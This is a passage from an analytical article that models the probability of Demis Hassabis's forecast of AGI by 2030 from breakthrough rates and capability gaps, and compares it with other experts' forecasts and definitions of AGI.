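Suppose A is 0.9, because if known methods are enough, the remaining work is mostly engineering and spending, and the industry is doing plenty of both. A total of 0.5 then requires B to be only 0.1, so Hassabis would have to believe that needing a breakthrough almost rules out AGI by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with his remark, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, that he would back his own laboratory to make any missing breakthroughs.

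He may therefore have a lower value of A in mind. If A is 0.7, B is 0.3, which seems more natural for someone with his confidence in his researchers. That value of A would also mean that even if today's methods are sufficient in principle, there is a 30% chance that companies won't reach AGI by 2030.

Another possibility is that the odds of needing a breakthrough aren't even. In December he told Axios that people would probably find in hindsight that one or two more had been required. If he thinks there is an 80% chance of that, the formula becomes P = 0.2A + 0.8B. With A at 0.9 and P at 0.5, B is 0.4.

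His later forecasts imply higher values. "2030 is when I expect it" suggests that P was above 0.5 by May. If P was 0.65, A was 0.9, and the odds of needing a breakthrough were still even, then B was 0.4. What he said in October seems to fit a P of 0.8, which would raise B to 0.7. By October, he would have to think that a missing breakthrough was likely to arrive in time, or that AGI probably didn't need one.

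### How often breakthroughs come

The value of B depends on how often breakthroughs happen. Hassabis told Axios that he meant breakthroughs on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo. AlphaGo appeared in 2016 and the transformer in 2017, so there were two in the ten years to 2026, or one every five years on average. Two events are far too few to establish a rate, and these two came only a year apart. Including the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in 2024, would give a higher rate.

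Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of one every five years. The chances of getting at least one or at least two within t years are

at least one: 1 − e^(−t/5)

at least two: 1 − e^(−t/5)(1 + t/5)

From late May 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.6 years, which gives a 60% chance of at least one breakthrough and a 23% chance of at least two. In the Bloomberg interview, Hassabis also allowed that AGI might need a "small handful, less than five". If it needed four, the chance of having them all by then would be between 1% and 2%.

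These figures hold only if a breakthrough is useful on the day it happens and is the one AGI needs. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out. Companies now act on new ideas far faster, but they would still have to test a new method at full scale, train a model with it and find out what it had broken. AI may also be speeding up research. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though new ideas may not come twice as fast.

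| Assumption | At least one in time | At least two in time |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough every five years | 60% | 23% |
| The same, but each takes two years to put to use | 41% | 10% |
| Breakthroughs come twice as often | 84% | 55% |
| Twice as often, and each takes two years to put to use | 65% | 28% |

These assumptions change the total, P, only moderately. Suppose that AGI, if it needs breakthroughs, is equally likely to need one or two. The chance that they arrive in time is then the average of 60% and 23%, or about 42%. If the rest of the work then has a 90% chance of being finished in time, B is 0.38 and P is 0.64. Adding the two-year delay lowers P only to 0.56.

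Lower confidence in the engineering makes a bigger difference. If the chance of finishing that work is 60% instead of 90%, whether or not a breakthrough is needed, P falls from 0.64 to 0.43. Most of the probability comes from the half of the calculation in which no breakthrough is needed, so Hassabis's date depends mainly on whether better versions of known methods can close every gap by 2030. A new invention as important as the transformer matters less than he suggests in interviews.

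### Closing every gap at once

"Every gap" is a demanding condition, because in Hassabis's definition a system is only as good as its weakest ability. In late May he listed four gaps: world physics, memory, consistency and continual learning. Suppose each has an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2030, which is again an assumption. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them close is

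0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If all four gaps depend on the same thing, so that either all of them close or none does, the chance is 80%. The same estimate for each gap can therefore imply that AGI by 2030 is either fairly unlikely or very likely, depending on how the gaps are related.

The odds of closing every gap also fall as the list grows. Adding planning, creativity, physical skill and the ability to recognize uncertainty brings the total to eight. If each gap has an independent 80% chance of closing, the chance that all eight close is 17%. For even odds overall, each would need a 92% chance.

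The gaps are probably not independent. Some of what looked like poor planning in ARC-AGI-3 turned out to be poor memory, and Hassabis thinks long-term planning requires a world model. Closing any of the gaps also depends on continued investment and a supply of chips. These links raise the estimate from 41% towards 80%. But work on one gap takes researchers and computing power from the others, and a company that can sell better coding agents now may postpone work on robot hands.

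Forecasting the gaps separately would be useful, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right. But multiplying eight cautious estimates gives a tiny probability whether or not the caution is justified, because it ignores what the gaps have in common.

The same logic applies to dates. Suppose four independent gaps will each close at some point between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, with every moment equally likely. Each gap has a 50% chance of closing by the end of 2028, but the chance that all four have closed doesn't reach 50% until May 2030. A researcher who correctly estimates when a typical gap will close can still predict AGI more than a year too early.

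### A near date and a list of unsolved problems

Critics of Hassabis's forecast object that a list of unsolved research problems is hard to reconcile with a near date. The problems on his list are old. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in the late 1980s, and they have been trying to make machines plan through subgoals for at least as long. Hassabis isn't sure whether the list is complete, or whether solving the problems will take new ideas. The field also has a long record of optimism. The scientists who proposed the founding workshop of AI research in 1955 thought a carefully chosen group could make significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer.

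Hassabis can point to his own record in reply. In 2010, DeepMind's founders planned a project of about twenty years, which would end in 2030. Sixteen years in, he told a Stanford audience that the "broad arcs" of the plan had gone "unbelievably well", McDowell reports. That record is evidence of good judgment, since very few people in 2010 expected anything like today's systems. It is weaker evidence about the project's last few years, which may contain the hardest parts.

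He also expects progress to be uneven over time. In the October interview, he compared scientific progress to systems that improve slowly at first and then jump, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). Neural networks fit this pattern. Their main training method was well known by the late 1980s, but faster chips and larger datasets did not make it clearly better than the alternatives at recognising images until 2012. The age of a problem is therefore a poor guide to how much longer it will last. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been open for more than 160 years when Levent Alpöge and Claude produced the proof that Lean's maintainers certified this November.

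The best reply is that some gaps have been shrinking without any breakthrough. In March, unfamiliar games and long texts were still serious weaknesses for AI. Both became strengths within months, and neither improvement required a new idea.

This reply works well only for memory in text and for planning in small, well-defined worlds. There has been no comparable progress in continual learning, where the methods that prevent forgetting have mostly been used to teach facts to small models, or in the physics of generated video. The complaint is strongest for these two gaps, and a forecast of AGI in two to three years requires both to close almost as quickly as the others did.

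### What others expect

Other forecasts range from "already here" to "decades away", partly because the forecasters aren't all predicting the same thing.

Dario Amodei has been the most specific of the optimists. In early 2025 he expected a model that could match a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and at Davos he thought this prediction wouldn't be far off. He expected models to become good at coding and AI research, companies to use them to build the next generation sooner, and the cycle to speed up. Making chips and training models would still take time, he said, but he found it hard to see how reaching such a model could take longer than a few years.

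He also said that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do. In August, people at OpenAI still often had to step in when agents took on longer tasks. That was early in the period he gave, but it suggests that he expected this somewhat too soon.

Elon Musk said in December 2025 that he thought AGI would arrive in 2026, according to Business Chief. Sam Altman has suggested the end of the decade, Observer reports. Shane Legg, Hassabis's cofounder, has for years given even odds of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028, meaning a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. He expects a system that matches the best human minds to take some years longer.

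A media column by 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, collects several views from this autumn. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, replied "now" when a podcast host asked how many years away AGI was, then said thousands of agents had no chance of building a company like his. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put superintelligence five to ten years away. Yann LeCun hoped at best to show within five years that his own field of research was on the right path. The column is a light-hearted summary, so it is better evidence of how much these people disagree than of their exact positions.

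Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google Brain, thinks AGI is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East. The 2,778 AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* were also more cautious than company heads. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The survey is too old to show what researchers think now.

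| Who | Forecast | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, September 2026 | Already here | AGI, but unable to build a company like Nvidia |
| Musk, December 2025 | 2026 | AGI |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Not far off 2026 or 2027 | A model at Nobel level in many fields |
| Legg | Even odds by 2028 | Typical human thinking |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All human cognitive abilities |
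| Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | Superintelligence |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | Superintelligence |
| Researchers, 2023 | Even odds by 2047 | Every task, better and more cheaply |
| Ng, May 2026 | Decades away | AGI |

Company heads have products to sell and investors to persuade, which may lead them to predict earlier dates for AGI. Ng and LeCun also run or advise companies, and LeCun's depends on large language models falling short. The academic researchers have less at stake, but most of them don't see unreleased models. None of these groups is clearly more trustworthy than the others.

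### How the definition moves the date

The survey also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about occupations instead of tasks, and they gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers may have pictured quite different things, or they may have had no settled view.

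Forecasting sites try to avoid this problem by fixing the test in advance. Metaculus, where people compete to make accurate predictions, has a question about when the first general AI will arrive. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against determined judges, do well on a broad set of exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its parts. But a system could do all of this without learning from experience or having an original idea, so even a perfect forecast of that date wouldn't settle when AGI in Hassabis's sense will arrive.

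By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a September briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He pointed out that the term no longer had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

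A claim this loose is almost impossible to refute. OpenAI's founding charter used a more definite description of AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". On that definition the claim looks premature, because none of the six models tested on Epoch AI's ordinary office tasks, including Astra's successor, did them to the standard expected of an employee. But "most" requires much less than Hassabis's "all", so a system might well meet OpenAI's definition years before it meets his.

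Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study of consultants that gave jaggedness its name, suggested in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 might be a "jagged AGI", better than humans at enough things to change how people work but still unreliable at others. From one prompt, o3 had invented a cheese shop with slogans, a financial plan and a mock-up of its website. It then failed a riddle because the wording resembled a famous one with a different answer. By Mollick's standard, AGI may have arrived before Hassabis made any of his forecasts for 2026.

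The World Economic Forum's AGI council uses a working definition that covers human-like thinking "in a range of digital settings". Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council, said early this year that some systems could already do this to some extent. Because the definition is limited to digital settings, it doesn't require a robot that can clear a kitchen, which might otherwise be the last requirement to be met.

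Hassabis hasn't been entirely clear about whether AGI requires physical skill. At Davos he included physical intelligence. In July, he defined AGI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* as having "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", which may or may not include controlling hands. In the Bloomberg interview he expected a "breakthrough moment" in robotics within 18 months to two years, or between mid-2027 and early 2028. If physical skill counts, his October forecast leaves robots between about nine months and just over two years to get from that moment to human level. That seems very fast, given that he considers robots' hands one of the main obstacles.

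A simple example shows why definitions that differ by one word can give such different dates. Suppose there are ten abilities, and AI reaches human level in one of them each year from 2022 to 2031. A definition that requires most of the abilities is met in 2027, and one that requires all of them is met in 2031. If the last ability instead takes until 2045, the second definition is met 14 years later, but the date for the first doesn't change.

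Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has argued that the unevenness may well last. Some work is much easier to check than other work, and some depends on knowledge nobody has written down, so AI could keep advancing quickly in some areas while lagging in others. Hassabis expects the opposite. He said in February that companies must fix jaggedness before AGI can arrive.

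His practical argument for smoothness is that a system which handles 95% of a task still needs supervision. According to Stellar Moments, he said it has to be good at the whole task before people can "fire and forget". That is true when one agent is given a whole job. But a company can also give the last 5% to a person and use AI for the rest, and the effects on employment and science could be very large long before any system has all the abilities on his list. If Toner is right, 2030 could be a reasonable date to prepare for and still be too early for AGI as Hassabis defines it.
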